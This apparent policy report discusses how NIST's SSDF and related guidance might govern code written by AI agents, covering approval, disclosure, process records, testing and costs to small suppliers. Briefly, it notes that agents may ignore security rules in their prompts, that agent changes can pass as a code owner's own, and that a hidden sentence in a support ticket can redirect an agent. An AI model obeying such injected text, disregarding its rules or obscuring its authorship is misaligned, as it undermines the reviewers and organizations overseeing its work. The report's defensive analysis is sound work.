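| A person approves the work | Canadian and Singaporean guidance, comments to NIST | Somebody decided that this change should go ahead | Reviewers' time |
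| Contributors disclose AI use | OpenSSF's guide | The person who sent the code also wrote it | Missing and false disclosures |
| The organization keeps a process record | Optional under the SSDF | Somebody can later explain how the change came about | Storage, privacy and searching |
| The supplier proves something about the result | Parts of the SSDF, comments from industry | The author knew how to write sound code | Writing specifications and tests |

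Companies that commented to NIST, including ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta, want human oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Docusign gave the example of an agent that completes a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint. A person asked to approve that renewal can judge it because the price and terms fit on one page, but 2,000 lines of code are much harder to review well.

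Review time depends on how many changes need approval. If a company's 800 developers each merge 44 changes a month, reviewing each change for 15 minutes would take 8,800 hours a month, or 11 hours per developer. If reviewers instead spent 45 minutes on the riskiest tenth and left the rest to automated checks, the total would fall to 2,640 hours, or a little over three hours per developer. The second policy also allows a better review of the changes that matter most, provided the company ranks them correctly.

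The SSDF draft doesn't require human approval. One optional example has a code owner approve "all changes made to the code by others", but if an agent works through the code owner's account, its changes appear to be the owner's own. Another example, under PO.4.2, recommends automating decisions about whether software meets its security criteria. An organization could use it to justify having no human approval.

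A contributor can add a one-line statement that they used AI. The maintainer then knows not to assume that the contributor understands the code, and can ask for a demonstration or tests before spending an hour on the change. Disclosure is most useful when the maintainer and contributor don't know each other.

**Process records.** None of these documents requires a record of the agent's session. The SSDF allows one, because Booth and colleagues use a definition of provenance that "may also include personnel and processes". Under task PS.3.2, organizations collect provenance data for every component of a release, and a supplier could include the agent, its model and its instructions. These details are optional, so a supplier who records only the component's name and origin has also followed the task.

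A government that required such records would have to specify what they contain. Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all told NIST that standards for logging what agents do are underdeveloped. Splunk has a commercial interest because it sells software for analyzing logs, but the other two are nonprofit research groups. Requiring a specific format now could commit companies to one that few tools end up supporting.

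Proof about the result is the only one of the four that can replace an author's competence. If a test shows that one customer can't exceed 100 requests a minute across four servers, it matters much less whether the author had ever heard of the problem. Somebody still has to think of the requirement, so the work moves from checking the code to deciding what it should do.

Proving that an agent is reliable takes far more work than proving a property of one program. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, well above what agents achieve today. To show with a 95% confidence interval that an agent's failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, a company would need about 3,700 test runs without a failure. For a limit of 0.001%, it would need about 369,000.

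### Whether standards should mention AI at all

*What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, by Villa, makes the clearest case for AI-specific rules in the SSDF. Villa is a vice president at Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, and the article is a company blog post, not a formal comment on NIST's draft. Villa argues that the framework makes three assumptions that are no longer true: that tools give the same result each time, that people write code at a pace other people can review, and that developers can learn secure habits through training.

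Villa wants NIST to recognize that giving an agent security rules in its prompt is different from training a developer. Because the agent may ignore those rules, Villa proposes making code review under PW.7 and testing under PW.8 mandatory when AI writes the code. An AI reviewer could help, but the process should include checks that give the same result every time. Villa also wants the SSDF to put more weight on proof that code met a standard than on records of which AI tool someone used.

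Some of Villa's evidence is weaker than it looks. The post claims that agents' pull requests are larger than people's, but the figure it cites, 14 times more code, compares AI patches with those from older automated tools. Sonar also reports about 1,200 security issues per million lines of unchecked AI code, but gives no matching figure for unchecked human code. Sonar's study of over 4,400 AI-written submissions is more relevant. It found no correlation between passing unit tests and the quality or security of the code.

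Sonar would benefit commercially if NIST adopted the proposal, since it sells the kind of check that would become mandatory. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Sonar's checks do have an advantage over a second model because their mistakes are less likely to match the agent's. But PW.7 allows a company to choose tools over human reviewers, so making PW.7 mandatory wouldn't ensure that a person read anything.

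A rule that applies "when AI is the author" would also need to define authorship. An engineer might accept one suggested line, rewrite half of an agent's function, or submit an agent's work unchanged. Microsoft's trouble with its Copilot labels shows how easily software can misattribute authorship. To avoid the stricter rule, a supplier could have an engineer edit a few lines and then call the result human-written.

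Several trade associations asked NIST for voluntary, risk-based guidance, in which the level of checking depends on what could go wrong, whoever wrote the code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach, but its requirements are binding. Aniszczyk and colleagues write that AI "does not change the fundamentals of open source security", though it makes attacks, reports and fixes arrive faster.

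Risk-based rules last longer than rules that describe specific tools. Nearly four years passed between SSDF version 1.1 and the draft of version 1.2, while GitHub went from AI reviewers that could only comment to ones whose approvals can count toward a merge. A standard that described the coding agents of early 2025 would already be out of date. Risk-based rules also treat careless human authors and careless agents alike, which is fair to customers because an outage harms them equally whichever one caused it.

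Their weakness is that a risk assessment can leave out the facts that human authors used to supply. Suppose two changes to the ordering service handle the same data and perform the same function, but an engineer can explain every choice in the first and nobody has read the second. An assessment based only on function and data would put them in the same category, even though the second needs more checking because nobody has yet asked the questions that might reveal a flaw.

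A standard could deal with this through rules that apply however the code was written. For example, it could require extra testing for any change that nobody on the team can explain, or prohibit the person who requested a change from acting as its independent reviewer. Both rules would cover agent-written code without having to define it, as well as changes copied from a website or left behind by a contractor.

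This approach works less well for protecting the agent itself. A sentence hidden in a support ticket can redirect an agent in a way it wouldn't redirect an engineer, so rules about what an agent may read and which systems it can reach have to mention agents. NIST's planned overlays are a suitable place for those rules. Code the agent writes can mostly remain under the rules that apply to everyone.

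### The cost to small suppliers

Both approaches could be expensive for small companies. ACT, a trade group for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources could shut out small developers. A company with two engineers can run a free scanner, but it may not be able to afford a separate team of verifier agents or years of log storage. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a similar divide in open source between developers who can pay for AI tools and those who can't.

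Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but don't yet see much danger that a single company will shape the rules to suit itself, because the comments came from firms that sell many different parts of an agent system. They worry more that NIST will choose one technical design, which every other firm would then have to build around. They see the same risk in certification schemes and in any mandatory software layer that enforces limits on agents.

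They also doubt that a voluntary standard stays voluntary for long. A court may use it to judge whether a company was careless, an insurer may ask about it, and a government buyer may copy it into a contract. If NIST added an optional example about agents to the SSDF, the online shop might have to follow it in practice. NIST would thus have reason to word the example carefully, but it could also change how companies check agent-written code without any new law.

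### What nobody has proposed

No government or standards body appears to have defined how different a checking agent must be from the agent that wrote the code. The aviation and space standards define independence for people and organizations. A supplier can therefore call a second session of the same model an independent reviewer without contradicting an official definition.

There also appears to be no official test of whether a reviewer understood a change. Canada's guidance makes users responsible for validating the result, and ANSSI and BSI recommend that developers be able to reproduce it, but neither explains how an outsider could confirm this. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits would provide a way to do so, but they remain an academic proposal.

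NIST could fill such gaps with a "community profile", which adds recommendations and examples to the SSDF for a particular use, as SP 800-218A does for AI models. It could write another for organizations whose agents write code, and would not have to revise the main text. NIST's list of possible next steps includes a baseline for open-source software and a practical demonstration of the framework, but nothing on AI-written code.

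Other organizations can also write profiles, and NIST offers to list them on its website. As of its latest account, NIST knew of no third-party profiles. A group such as OpenSSF could use the format to define when an AI reviewer counts as independent, what a supplier should record about each session, and which changes a person has to read. Buyers could then name the profile in a contract while NIST finishes its revision.
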